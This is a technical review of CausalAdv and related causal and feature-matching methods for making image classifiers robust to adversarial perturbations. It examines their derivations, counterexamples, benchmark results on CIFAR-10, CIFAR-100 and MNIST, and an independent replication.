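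The label distribution shifts if the attack changes what the image shows, or if the image was already ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues assume that attacks don't change the content, because such changes would fool people too. This assumption is only roughly right on CIFAR-10, where Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about one attacked image in ten no longer fits its label.

Tang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting $Y$ stand for the network's prediction. They write the attack as

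$$\max_\delta \; P(Y=\hat y \mid X = x+\delta) - P\big(Y=\hat y \mid do(X=x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is the class the attacker wants. The second term is the prediction based on causal features alone, and they require the perturbation to leave it unchanged. The attacker can therefore only increase the part of the prediction that comes from spurious features. This makes clear what shifts, although it also assumes from the start that attacks exploit spurious correlations.

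Zhang and colleagues address this problem in a similar way. In an appendix, they use the classifier's predicted distribution, $Q_\theta(Y \mid X)$, to link the natural and adversarial distributions. They add that training the classifier also changes the adversarial distribution, because the attack depends on $\theta$. This makes sense of alignment, but in practice it means training the network to predict the original labels of attacked images, as standard adversarial training already does. They acknowledge that their objective reduces to that method when they drop the style term and the loss on clean images. The causal argument therefore has to justify the style term.

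The argument also depends on whether style includes $E$. If style means lighting, background and camera position, an attack of 8/255 doesn't intervene on style, because $E$ enters the image through its own arrow and leaves $S$ unchanged. A network can then be insensitive to $S$ and still be sensitive to $E$. If style means everything in the image that doesn't determine the label, $E$ is part of style. The claim that a network that ignores style is robust is then true by definition, but it doesn't explain anything about attacks.

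### A two-pixel example

The following example is original to this report. Let content $C$ and style $S$ be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, and let the label be $Y = C$. The image has two pixels. Pixel $A$ is $C$ XOR $S$, which is 1 only when the coins differ, and pixel $B$ is $S$.

| Content $C$ | Style $S$ | Pixel $A$ | Pixel $B$ | Label $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
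| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither pixel alone helps predict the label, since each is 0 half the time in both classes, but together they determine it exactly, as $A$ XOR $B$. Pixel $B$ contains only style, yet a classifier that discards it can do no better than guess, so style information can be necessary for correct classification.

The perfect classifier is also invariant to style. Under $do(S=s)$ the pixels become $C$ XOR $s$ and $s$, and the classifier still outputs $C$. But if an attacker flips either pixel, the output is always wrong. When the two brightness levels are 8/255 apart, this flip is within the usual perturbation budget, so invariance to style does not imply robustness.

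One might object that nobody could do better here, because each attacked image is identical to a clean image of the other class. So add a third pixel $D$ that is black or white according to $C$, except in a random 5% of images, where it shows the wrong colour. The cause of these errors affects the image but not the label, so by definition it is style. Now compare two classifiers:

- **Reading $A$ and $B$:** 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. No intervention on style changes its answers.
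- **Reading $D$:** 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, because 8/255 can't turn black into white. An intervention that forces the colour error makes it wrong on every image.

Training with a loss that rewarded only accuracy and invariance to style would produce the fragile classifier. Real images needn't follow this pattern, but a causal argument for style invariance must include a reason why they don't.

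Zhang and colleagues can reply that CausalAdv aims for alignment, which does penalise the perfect classifier's fragility. With two pixels, a clean image with $A=1$ and $B=0$ always has label 1. After an attack on the perfect classifier, an image with those pixels always has label 0, so the two label distributions are as far apart as possible. Against the classifier that uses $D$, no permitted change helps the attacker, and if the attacker leaves the image alone, the natural and adversarial distributions coincide. Alignment therefore favours the robust classifier in this case, unlike style invariance, which favours the fragile one.

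### Alignment and invariance

"Handling style" can refer to any of three training targets:

| Target | Condition | What may still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Align label given image | $P(Y \mid X) = P_\theta(Y \mid X)$ | How individual styles contribute to the average |
| Align label given image and style | $P(Y \mid X,s) = P_\theta(Y \mid X,s)$ for every $s$ | The probability $P(s \mid X)$ of each style |
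| Remove dependence on style | $P(Y \mid X,s)$ is the same for every $s$ | Any difference between clean and attacked images |

The sheep example shows that alignment and style-independence can each hold without the other. If the probability of "sheep" is 0.9 for a close camera and 0.2 for a distant one, on clean and attacked images alike, the style-conditioned distributions are aligned but the label still depends on style. If the probability is 0.55 at both distances on clean images and 0.3 at both on attacked images, the label doesn't depend on style, but the distributions aren't aligned. If an attack swapped the 0.9 and 0.2, the average would stay at 0.55 as long as both distances remained equally likely, so aligning $P(Y \mid X)$ alone would not prevent this change.

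Missing the style-conditioned term may not matter, because a classifier outputs one label rather than one for each possible style, and an attack that leaves the overall prediction unchanged has failed. The term could still help during training, for example by penalising a representation that is about to become fragile, but that is an empirical claim about networks, and the decomposition itself gives no reason to expect it.

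Zhang and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the style-conditioned predictions on the clean and attacked versions of each CIFAR-10 image, then sorted the images into ten groups by divergence. CausalAdv was more robust than standard adversarial training on images with a large divergence, and they conclude that CausalAdv helps where the natural and adversarial distributions differ most. However, a successful attack usually changes the style-conditioned prediction a lot, whether or not style is the reason. To check whether style adds anything, one could sort the same images by how much the ordinary prediction changes and compare the results.

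### Other causal graphs and later criticism

Later and concurrent papers draw the graph differently. In Tang and colleagues' version, a confounder (a common cause of two variables) influences both the image and the prediction. Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, cite CausalAdv but also make style a common cause, $X \leftarrow S \rightarrow Y$. In their example of a dog on grass, the network learns the grass along with the dog. They want to cut the path from $S$ to $Y$. That path has no direct counterpart in Zhang and colleagues' graph.

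Part of this disagreement is about what $Y$ means. Tang's and Hua's teams use $Y$ for the network's prediction, which depends on the image, while Zhang's team uses it for the label. Editing a photograph of an animal does not change which animal was photographed, so in the graph from Zhang's team, $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ equals $P(Y)$. The causal effect that Tang and colleagues want a network to learn would therefore not exist if $Y$ were the label.

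The causal graphs still differ on a factual point, whether style predicts the label before conditioning on the image. Zhang and colleagues' graph implies that it doesn't, while the common-cause graphs fit collections in which grass usually appears with cows. Zhang and colleagues object that Tang and colleagues need a strong assumption, that confounding causes adversarial vulnerability, whereas their own approach needs only general ones. But their assumption that content and style are independent is also strong, and the cow photographs contradict it. Their argument could hold without it, since label and style can be correlated given the image under either graph. Their method of estimating style is more vulnerable because it relies on that independence.

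Debbi makes several criticisms of CausalAdv, of uneven quality:

- **It analyses spurious correlations more than it removes them.** This is a fair description, and Zhang and colleagues leave methods to "leverage or eliminate" the correlation to future work. Whether it is a weakness is less clear, since the two-pixel classifier needs style information to work at all.
- **It may fail where style is poorly represented, as in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.** Slant and stroke thickness would count as style there, so style isn't absent. Debbi also says that the evaluation covers only CIFAR, but the published paper includes MNIST.
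- **The causal graph scales badly to high-dimensional data.** The graph has seven variables however large the image is. Estimating style may well become harder with larger images, and the lack of an ImageNet test is a real gap.

Zhang and colleagues name *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) as the most relevant earlier work. Its NeurIPS meta-review recognised the paper's merits but found the causal part "somewhat decorative", because the interventions in its simple model amounted to ordinary conditioning. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their method, CausalAdv, by its soft intervention on the perturbation and its focus on adversarial attacks, but much of the criticism still applies. In CausalAdv, $do(E=0)$ means using clean images and the soft intervention means running an attack such as PGD, and adversarial training does both without a causal graph. The graph adds the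 proposal to align labels separately for each style, and the assumption that style is independent of content, which CausalAdv uses to estimate style.

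## The CausalAdv training loss and its results

CausalAdv's alignment objective adds two distances between the natural distribution $P$ and the adversarial distribution $P_\theta$. One compares the label given the image, the other the label given the image and a style:

$$\min_\theta \; d\big(P(Y \mid X),\, P_\theta(Y \mid X)\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\, d\big(P(Y \mid X,s),\, P_\theta(Y \mid X,s)\big).$$

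$d$ is any measure of how far apart two distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the style term. Training can't minimise this objective directly because neither distribution has a known formula. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each distance with ordinary classification losses.

### From distances to cross-entropy

Let $Q_\theta(Y \mid X)$ be the label probabilities that the network outputs. Instead of comparing $P$ with $P_\theta$, Zhang's team compares each of them with $Q_\theta$, using the KL divergence. As with TRADES, the KL divergence and the cross-entropy differ only by an entropy, here that of the labels, which is zero if the image settles the label. For a clean image $x$ with label $y$ and its attacked copy $x'$, the first distance becomes

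$$\mathrm{CE}\big(h(x'), y\big) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CE}\big(h(x), y\big),$$

where $h$ is the classifier and $\gamma$ is the weight on clean images. So far this is adversarial training with some clean images mixed in.

The style distance gets the same two terms from a second classifier $g$, the style head, which receives only an estimate $\hat s$ of the image's style. The full training loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(h(x'), y\big) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CE}\big(h(x), y\big) + \lambda\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(g(\hat s(x')), y\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(g(\hat s(x)), y\big)\Big].$$

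The paper allows a separate weight on the last term but sets it to 1 in every experiment.

The style head and the label head (the final layer of $h$) share all the layers that compute the image's representation. The style head can affect the network's predictions only by changing those shared layers during training, and it is not used for classification afterward.

The loss doesn't quite match the objective, which conditions on both the image and the style, because the style head receives only $\hat s$. Zhang and colleagues describe this input as an integrated representation of the two. How much of the image it retains matters a good deal, because in their causal graph style helps to predict the label only once the image is known.

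### How the loss estimates style

Write $r(x)$ for the representation, which in a ResNet-18 is a list of 512 numbers. The label head multiplies it by a weight matrix $W_c$ to get the logits, and CausalAdv treats these logits as the estimate of content. The style estimate is a Gaussian random variable,

$$\hat s(x) = W_s\, r(x) + \sigma n,$$

where $n$ is standard normal noise and $W_s$ picks out directions orthogonal to the rows of $W_c$. For CIFAR-10, $W_c$ has ten rows, so at least 502 of the 512 directions are left over for style.

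"Style" here means the part of the representation that the label head doesn't use. If the directions are orthogonal in the ordinary sense, moving the representation along any of them changes no logit, so by construction the label head's output doesn't depend on the estimated style, even before training.

The causal graph treats content and style as independent, and Lemma 1 of the paper gives conditions under which their estimates are independent too. It assumes that the representation follows a Gaussian distribution with some covariance matrix $M$, and it requires

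$$W_s M W_c^\top = 0 .$$

This makes the covariance between the two estimates zero, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence. The matrix $M$ is necessary because directions that are orthogonal in the ordinary sense can still be correlated. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, $r_1$ and $r_2$, each with variance 1 and with covariance 0.5 between them, and the label head uses $r_1$. The direction $r_2$ is orthogonal to $r_1$ but correlated with it. Under the lemma, the second direction would instead be $r_2 - 0.5\,r_1$, whose covariance with $r_1$ is zero.

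The Gaussian assumption is doubtful for a trained classifier. The last layer of a ResNet-18 averages values that are never negative, and training pulls the classes into separate clusters, so a single Gaussian is a poor fit. Without that assumption, zero covariance is a much weaker condition than independence. For example, if content takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and style is its square, their covariance is zero even though content determines style.

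Even where the lemma holds, it concerns two linear functions of one network's representation. It gives no reason to think the leftover directions correspond to lighting, texture or camera position.

### What the style head learns

Part of the loss falls when the style head correctly predicts the label from the estimated style, on both clean and attacked images. To lower this part, the shared layers have to put information about the label into the leftover directions and keep it there under attack. The loss therefore stabilises the association between style and label, which is the aim of alignment, rather than removing it. A loss designed to remove the association would favour a representation from which the style head could predict the label no better than chance.

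The reward also conflicts with Lemma 1. If the style estimate were independent of the logits, and the logits identified every label correctly, the style estimate would also be independent of the label. The style head could then do no better than output the class frequencies, for a loss of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ on CIFAR-10. A lower loss means that either the style estimate depends on the logits or the logits don't identify every label correctly.

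The noise in $\hat s$ stands in for the average over all possible styles. For a linear style head with weight vector $w_k$ for class $k$, Zhang and colleagues avoid sampling by using an upper bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(\hat s), y\big) \le \log \sum_k \exp\Big( (w_k - w_y)^\top \mu(x) + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \|w_k - w_y\|^2 \Big),$$

where $\mu(x) = W_s r(x)$ is the mean of the style estimate. The bound follows from Jensen's inequality and the standard formula for the average of an exponentiated Gaussian.

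In effect, the bound raises the score of every wrong class by an amount that grows with the noise. With two classes, weight vectors a distance of 2 apart and $\sigma = 1$, the increase is 2. If the correct class leads by 3, the loss without noise is about 0.05, but the bound is 0.31 because the lead shrinks to 1. To keep the bound low, the style head needs a wider margin than it would without noise, or weight vectors that are closer together.

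This formula covers only a linear head. The main published results use a neural network as the style head, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

### A missing term in the derivation

Appendix A of the paper justifies the step from distances to cross-entropy with an inequality for the total variation distance. With two classes, this distance is simply the difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to one of the classes. For an image $x$ and its attacked copy $x'$, the printed inequality reads

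$$d\big(P(Y|x), P_\theta(Y|x')\big) \le d\big(P_\theta(Y|x'), Q_\theta(Y|x')\big) + d\big(P(Y|x), Q_\theta(Y|x)\big).$$

If $x$ and $x'$ were the same image, this would be the triangle inequality, with the network's prediction as the middle point. For an image and its attacked copy there are two predictions, and a correct bound has to include the distance between them:

$$d\big(Q_\theta(Y|x),\, Q_\theta(Y|x')\big).$$

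TRADES penalises this same gap, measured with the KL divergence.

A two-class case shows the printed bound failing. Half of all images have brightness 0 and label 0, and the other half have brightness 2 and label 1. The attacker may change brightness by at most 1, and the network's probability for label 1 is half the brightness. The worst attack moves every image to brightness 1, where half the images have label 1 and the network outputs 0.5. For a bright image:

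| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Natural probability of label 1 at brightness 2 | 1 |
| Adversarial probability of label 1 at brightness 1 | 0.5 |
| Network's prediction at brightness 2 | 1 |
| Network's prediction at brightness 1 | 0.5 |
| Left side of the printed bound | 0.5 |
| Right side of the printed bound | 0 |
| Omitted distance between the two predictions | 0.5 |

The network matches both distributions perfectly, so the right side is zero, but the distributions differ by 0.5. Adding the omitted distance makes the two sides equal.

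The training loss does reflect the problem. Each attacked image keeps its own label, so the cross-entropy at brightness 1 is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The KL divergence is zero there only because it subtracts the entropy of the labels, which the training loss does not subtract.

More generally, let $q$ and $q'$ be the probabilities that the network gives to the correct label on the clean and the attacked image. The distance between the two predictions is at most $(1-q) + (1-q')$, and $1 - q \le -\log q$, so

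$$d\big(h(x), h(x')\big) \le \mathrm{CE}\big(h(x), y\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(h(x'), y\big).$$

Two predictions that are both confident in the same label can't be far apart, so a low loss on clean and attacked images also keeps the omitted distance small. This holds even with $\gamma = 0$, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged, which means the clean loss can't exceed the worst-case loss. But this argument applies equally to standard adversarial training, and it doesn't support the style terms.

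The derivation in the appendix has another loose step. Pinsker's inequality bounds a total variation distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, but the training loss uses the KL divergence without the square root. The two can differ considerably when the divergence is small (at a divergence of 0.02, the bound is 0.1, five times as much), although Zhang and colleagues argue that they are close unless the divergence is very large. Both reach zero at the same point, however, and training with the square roots brought no benefit. Robust accuracy under PGD fell from 54.4% to 53.0% for one variant of CausalAdv and from 54.6% to 54.1% for the other.

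### The two variants and their baselines

Setting $\lambda = \gamma = 0$ gives standard adversarial training. CausalAdv-M keeps $\gamma = 0$ and switches the style terms on.

CausalAdv-T replaces the true label in the loss on attacked images with the network's prediction on the clean image. Without the style terms, this loss becomes TRADES with $\beta = 1/\gamma$. Each variant therefore has a matched baseline, which is one of the paper's strengths. However, CausalAdv-M differs from its baseline in one further way, because its style head also trains on clean images, which standard adversarial training never uses.

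For the CIFAR experiments, the team trained each network for 120 epochs against ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD or C&W. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at the best checkpoint of each run:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% | 51.00% |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.42% | 54.44% | 52.51% |
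| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% | 51.39% |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.22% | 54.55% | 52.95% |

CausalAdv-M gains 2.5 points under PGD and 1.5 under C&W but loses 3.1 points of clean accuracy. Compared with TRADES, it is about one point less accurate on clean images and about one point more robust. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 in the original TRADES experiments on ResNet-18 traded clean accuracy for robustness at a similar rate, so CausalAdv-M could be just another point on the TRADES trade-off curve.

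The evidence of improvement is stronger for CausalAdv-T. Compared with TRADES, it is 0.9 points more accurate under PGD and 1.6 points more accurate under C&W, but 0.2 points less accurate on clean data. Its standard deviations across runs are 0.16 and 0.26 points. The paper doesn't report standard deviations for the baselines, but unless TRADES varies much more, the C&W gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

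The ResNet-18 baselines in the CausalAdv paper also look reasonably strong. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods, lists 49.5% under PGD-20 and 49.2% under C&W for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, and 53.2% and 50.8% for TRADES. All four figures are lower than those in the CausalAdv paper, although the attack settings may differ.

The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100. CausalAdv-M raises accuracy under C&W from 24.0% to 25.4% and lowers clean accuracy from 56.0% to 54.1%. Compared with TRADES, CausalAdv-T raises C&W accuracy from 24.1% to 25.7% and lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points. On MNIST, where every method exceeds 95% under PGD with a budget of 0.3, the gains are 0.6 points for CausalAdv-M and 0.2 for CausalAdv-T.

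### AutoAttack results

Zhang and colleagues also report AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. They compare against hypersphere embedding, a strong variant of adversarial training that normalises features and class weights.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.63% | 53.65% | 53.58% | 49.58% |
| CausalAdv-M | 85.24% | 55.17% | 55.68% | 51.56% |
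| TRADES | 84.32% | 56.69% | 54.87% | 52.46% |
| CausalAdv-T | 84.19% | 57.36% | 55.75% | 54.09% |
| Hypersphere embedding | – | – | – | 53.74% |

AutoAttack suits this method well because a CausalAdv network at test time is an ordinary classifier with no noise or additional component. The gains of 2.0 points for CausalAdv-M and 1.6 for CausalAdv-T are the best evidence in the paper.

These gains also persist under a stronger attack, whereas gains from gradient masking usually don't. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy by 4.1 points for standard adversarial training and 4.2 for TRADES, compared with 3.6 for CausalAdv-M and 3.3 for CausalAdv-T. If the two attacks ran on the same checkpoints, both variants' lead over the baselines was wider under AutoAttack.

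The baseline for standard adversarial training looks weak. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped version on RobustBench would reach about 52.6% robust accuracy after a correction for its wider network. That is three points above the 49.58% in the table and one point above CausalAdv-M. CausalAdv-M's gain over its own baseline may well be real in the team's training set-up, but better settings for plain adversarial training seem to give a larger gain.

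The discrepancy is smaller for TRADES, and CausalAdv-T is still about one point ahead of the original TRADES network on the leaderboard. One point is a small lead when no spread is reported, and the 0.35-point lead over hypersphere embedding is too small to count as an improvement.

The ranking of CausalAdv-M and TRADES also reverses on this network. CausalAdv-M now has 0.9 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and 0.9 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. Again, a change in $\beta$ might produce differences of about this size.

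### The tests for gradient masking

Zhang and colleagues argue from the masking checklist that their gains are genuine. All their figures here come from CausalAdv-M on a ResNet-18, at the last checkpoint of training:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Black-box PGD-20 | 83.65% |
| FGSM | 59.17% |
| PGD-20 | 51.82% |
| PGD-20 on the full CausalAdv loss | 51.68% |
| C&W-20 | 50.93% |
| PGD-100 | 48.05% |

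The order matches the checklist, but the black-box comparison is a very weak test because the attack lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points from the clean accuracy of 83.72% at this checkpoint.

Accuracy falls by 3.8 points when PGD runs for 100 steps instead of 20, so 20 steps were far from enough and the PGD-20 figure is too high. The paper gives this problem too little attention. It counts the fall in the method's favour, because a stronger attack should do more damage.

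Networks trained with standard adversarial training tend to lose much less robust accuracy when the attack takes more steps. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), which tests networks of two sizes on harder datasets, they lose 0.2 to 1.0 points, or at most 3% of their robust accuracy, when PGD goes from 10 to 100 steps. CausalAdv-M loses 7% of its robust accuracy, even though its comparison starts from the stronger 20-step attack.

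The paper has no 100-step result for its baseline, standard adversarial training, which has 46.4% accuracy under PGD-20 at the last checkpoint. If the baseline also lost 3% of that accuracy at 100 steps, it would fall to about 45%, and CausalAdv-M's lead would shrink from 5.4 points to about three. Some of the reported gain at this checkpoint probably comes from stopping the attack too early.

An adaptive attack that ran PGD on the full CausalAdv loss, including the style terms, lowered accuracy by only 0.14 points. This result is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the method is "genuinely robust". The style head does not affect the prediction, so an attack that also targets it wastes part of its perturbation budget, and running PGD for longer lowered accuracy far more.

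### Robust overfitting

CausalAdv-M loses less robustness late in training than its baseline. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, robust accuracy falls from 51.9% at the best checkpoint to 46.4% at the last with standard adversarial training, and from 54.4% to 51.8% with CausalAdv-M. The paper's text gives the second drop as 54.44% to 50.93%, but 50.93% is a C&W result, and the last-checkpoint accuracy under the same attack as the 54.44% is the higher 51.8%.

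To check whether the style terms only delay overfitting, the team extended training to 200 epochs. Standard adversarial training ended at about 44%, and CausalAdv-M again lost much less.

The other experiments give a more mixed picture. These are the losses under PGD-20 between the best checkpoint and the last, in percentage points:

| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
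|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| CausalAdv-M | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| TRADES | 0.8 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| CausalAdv-T | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

On CIFAR-100, CausalAdv-M loses more to overfitting than its baseline does. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, TRADES shows almost no overfitting even without a style term, so there is little for CausalAdv-T to reduce. CausalAdv-T helps most clearly on the larger network, where it halves the loss from overfitting. The reduction in overfitting therefore seems to depend on the network and the dataset, and it is hard to see why it would if it came from removing fragile style correlations.

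### Ablations and tuning

CausalAdv-M's robustness depends on the choice of style head. With the linear head, the only one the derivation covers, its accuracy is 53.36% under PGD and 51.41% under C&W. The C&W figure is 0.4 points above standard adversarial training, while clean accuracy is 2.9 points lower. A neural network head raises the C&W figure to 52.51%. Most of CausalAdv-M's C&W gain therefore comes from using a neural network head, for which the paper has no bound. CausalAdv-T depends less on this choice, with 52.25% for the linear head and 52.95% for the neural network.

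The paper's ablation table is meant to separate the contributions of the individual loss terms on two datasets. Its CIFAR-100 columns repeat the CIFAR-10 numbers digit for digit, evidently by mistake, so they contain no information about CIFAR-100. The main results table has the real figures, which allow the same comparison:

| Change from standard adversarial training | CIFAR-10, PGD / C&W | CIFAR-100, PGD / C&W |
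|---|---|---|
| Add the style terms (CausalAdv-M) | +2.5 / +1.5 | +2.5 / +1.4 |
| Switch to TRADES | +1.7 / +0.4 | +2.8 / +0.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two changes have similar effects, which is roughly true under PGD. Under C&W, the style terms help by about a point and a half and TRADES hardly helps, which is a stronger result for the method than the one they claim.

None of these comparisons tests the parts of the style loss separately. CausalAdv-M adds an extra classifier, noise, an orthogonality condition and clean images together, so any of them might be responsible for the gain.

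The team also varied $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 2.0 and describes both variants as relatively insensitive to it. This is fair for CausalAdv-M on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under PGD stays between 53.2% and 54.4%. Its C&W accuracy drops from 52.5% to 51.4% and then rises to 52.7% over the three largest values of $\lambda$. A smooth effect of $\lambda$ doesn't explain this drop and rise, so differences of about one percentage point between single settings may be mostly noise.

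CausalAdv-T is sensitive to $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 2$ its clean accuracy is 74.4%, seven points below TRADES, and it is less robust than TRADES under every attack in the comparison. At $\lambda = 0.2$ it beats TRADES on every measure, but by only 0.3 points on clean images, 0.4 under PGD and 0.5 under C&W.

The sweep also allowed the result for each CausalAdv variant to be chosen from five settings, while each baseline appears with one. A sweep over the TRADES weight $\beta$ would have shown whether TRADES reaches the accuracy of CausalAdv-T at any value.

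### An independent run

Independent tests of CausalAdv seem to be scarce, although the paper by Zhang and colleagues has 31 Scopus citations and the code is public. One is *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness* (Ness, Marijan and Bose, 2023), which compared four methods that split an image into causal and non-causal signals, using a modified version of the CausalAdv code with a ResNet-18.

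Their CausalAdv network reached 80.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as CausalAdv-M's 80.4% in the original paper. Its accuracy averaged 45.4% over seven attacks, but this can't be compared with the original results because four of the attacks limit the total squared change to the image instead of the change per pixel. The team also trained on only 80% of the training images and kept the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy, which is a poor way to preserve robustness.

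CausalAdv was the most robust of the four methods on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, DICE, another causal method that trains on attacked images, came second with an average of 39.7%. The experiment by Ness and colleagues shows that other people can get CausalAdv to work. But it did not include a network trained with plain adversarial training, so it does not show whether the style terms improve on that baseline.

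To test how much the style estimate captures about the image, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from each signal and compared its error with that of a decoder given only a constant input. On CIFAR-10, CausalAdv's style estimate lowered the error by about 1.5%, compared with about 18% for its content estimate and about 39% for DICE's non-causal signal. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, CausalAdv's style estimate lowered the error by only 0.2%. The team measured the style estimate before adding the noise, so the noise can't explain why the reductions were so small.

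A signal that contained the lighting, background or dominant colours should help a decoder much more than that. So the style head is probably not learning from style in the everyday sense. It could still be learning from information about the label, since knowing that a picture shows a ship does little to help predict its individual pixels.

CausalAdv's content and style estimates are almost independent in these measurements, as intended in Lemma 1, but this may be because the style signal barely varies with the image, which would make it nearly independent of anything. Ness and colleagues cite earlier work on separating content from style that treats an uninformative style signal as a failure, but they leave open whether the same standard should apply to causal methods.

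Across all four methods and three datasets, they found that networks with better-separated signals lost less accuracy under attack, with a correlation of −0.82, and they call this strong evidence that separation helps. But the twelve networks differ in much more than separation. CaaM, which separates the signals least on average, uses no adversarial training, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 83.6% to 4.5% under attack. CAMA, which separates them most, has only 35.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so its accuracy can't drop much. When the team used accuracy under attack instead of the size of the drop, the correlation with separation was 0.43 and no longer statistically significant.

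## Matching the features of clean and attacked images

CausalAdv depends on an estimate of style, and in the independent tests that estimate contained very little of the image. Another group of methods needs no such estimate and instead trains a network to make its internal features match for clean and attacked images. An attacked image has the same content and style as its original, so in the causal graph this training targets only the network's dependence on the perturbation $E$.

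The approach comes from domain adaptation, where a network learns from labelled data of one kind (a domain), such as product photographs, and then has to work on another, such as phone snapshots. A common technique trains a second classifier, the discriminator, to recognise the domain from the network's features, and trains the network to produce features from which the discriminator cannot do so. For adversarial robustness, the two domains are clean and attacked images.

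### Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning

Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, add a discriminator to adversarial training. Their method, DIAL, has three parts:

- **The feature extractor** turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$.
- **The label head** $h$ predicts the class from those features. Together with the extractor it forms an ordinary classifier.
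- **The domain head** $D$ estimates the probability that the image was attacked. Only training uses it.

For each batch, PGD produces an attacked copy $x'$ of every image. The loss for one image and its copy is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(h(\phi(x)), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(\phi(x')), y\big) - \rho\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(D(\phi(x)), 0\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(D(\phi(x')), 1\big)\Big].$$

The bracket is the domain head's loss, with label 0 for clean images and 1 for attacked ones. Because of the minus sign in front of it, the extractor's loss falls when the domain head's loss rises. The domain head must still be trained to minimise the bracket, because a discriminator trained to maximise it would give the extractor no useful signal.

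A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain head allows a single backward pass to train both. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. The domain head therefore learns to separate the domains, while the extractor learns features that make them harder to separate. Levi and colleagues start with a small $\rho$ and increase it during training.

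With the best possible domain head, the average of the bracket is $2\log 2 - 2\,\mathrm{JS}$, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clean and attacked feature distributions (the mean KL divergence of each from their average). JS is zero only when the two distributions are identical, in which case the domain head can do no better than guess.

The loss above defines DIAL-CE. The other variant, DIAL-KL, replaces the label loss on attacked images with the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions, so it is TRADES with a domain head added.

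### Why the match has to hold for each class

The domain head does not receive the class label, so it can only compare the clean features as a whole with the attacked features as a whole. These overall distributions can match even if every attack succeeds. Suppose a network has one feature and two equally common classes:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of clean images | 0 | 1 |
| Feature of attacked images | 1 | 0 |

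Suppose classes A and B are equally common, clean images of A have feature 0 and clean images of B have feature 1, and the attack swaps the two features. Half the clean images and half the attacked images then have each feature, so the discriminator is at chance and the domain term is at its optimum. However, a label head that maps 0 to A and 1 to B has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. If 70% of images belonged to class A instead, the discriminator could identify the domain 70% of the time.

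*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample of this kind for domain adaptation in general, in which a better score on the training objective means a larger error on the new domain. The theory behind feature matching allows for such cases. A standard bound on the adversarial error $\varepsilon'$ is

$$\varepsilon' \le \varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + c,$$

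where $\varepsilon$ is the error on clean images, $d$ measures how well a discriminator can separate the domains, and $c$ is the smallest combined error that a single label head can have on both. In the swapped example $\varepsilon$ and $d$ are zero, but any label head that is right about a clean image is wrong about the attacked images with the same feature. So $c = 1$, and the bound permits an adversarial error of 100%. Papers on feature matching usually treat $c$ as a constant. It is constant for fixed features, but training changes the features, and nothing in the domain term keeps $c$ small.

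Giving the discriminator the class label excludes the swap. Among images of class A, feature 0 now always means clean and feature 1 always means attacked, so the discriminator is right every time and the penalty is large. If the features do match within every class, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy:

$$\sum_y P(y)\,P\big(h(\phi(x'))=y \mid y\big) = \sum_y P(y)\,P\big(h(\phi(x))=y \mid y\big).$$

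This holds only for the attack that produced $x'$.

In causal terms, the features of clean and attacked images should match given the content. Class-conditional matching uses the label in place of the content, but the label is coarser. A sitting cat and a running cat have different shapes but the same label, so this matching allows an attack to give one the features of the other, which does not harm classification.

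Pairwise matching is stricter. It compares each attacked image with its own original, which fixes content and style as well as the label. In the example, every pair differs by 1, so the penalty is as large as it can be. TRADES does this with predictions rather than features. (*Robust Alignment* uses "alignment" in another sense, for agreement between the input space and the network's latent space.)

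DIAL also avoids this problem, but because of its other losses rather than its domain head. DIAL-CE also trains on the correct labels of attacked images, and DIAL-KL penalises each change in prediction, so both would have a very high loss on the swapped network. Those losses already produce robustness, so the domain head's effect has to be measured as a gain over training with them alone.

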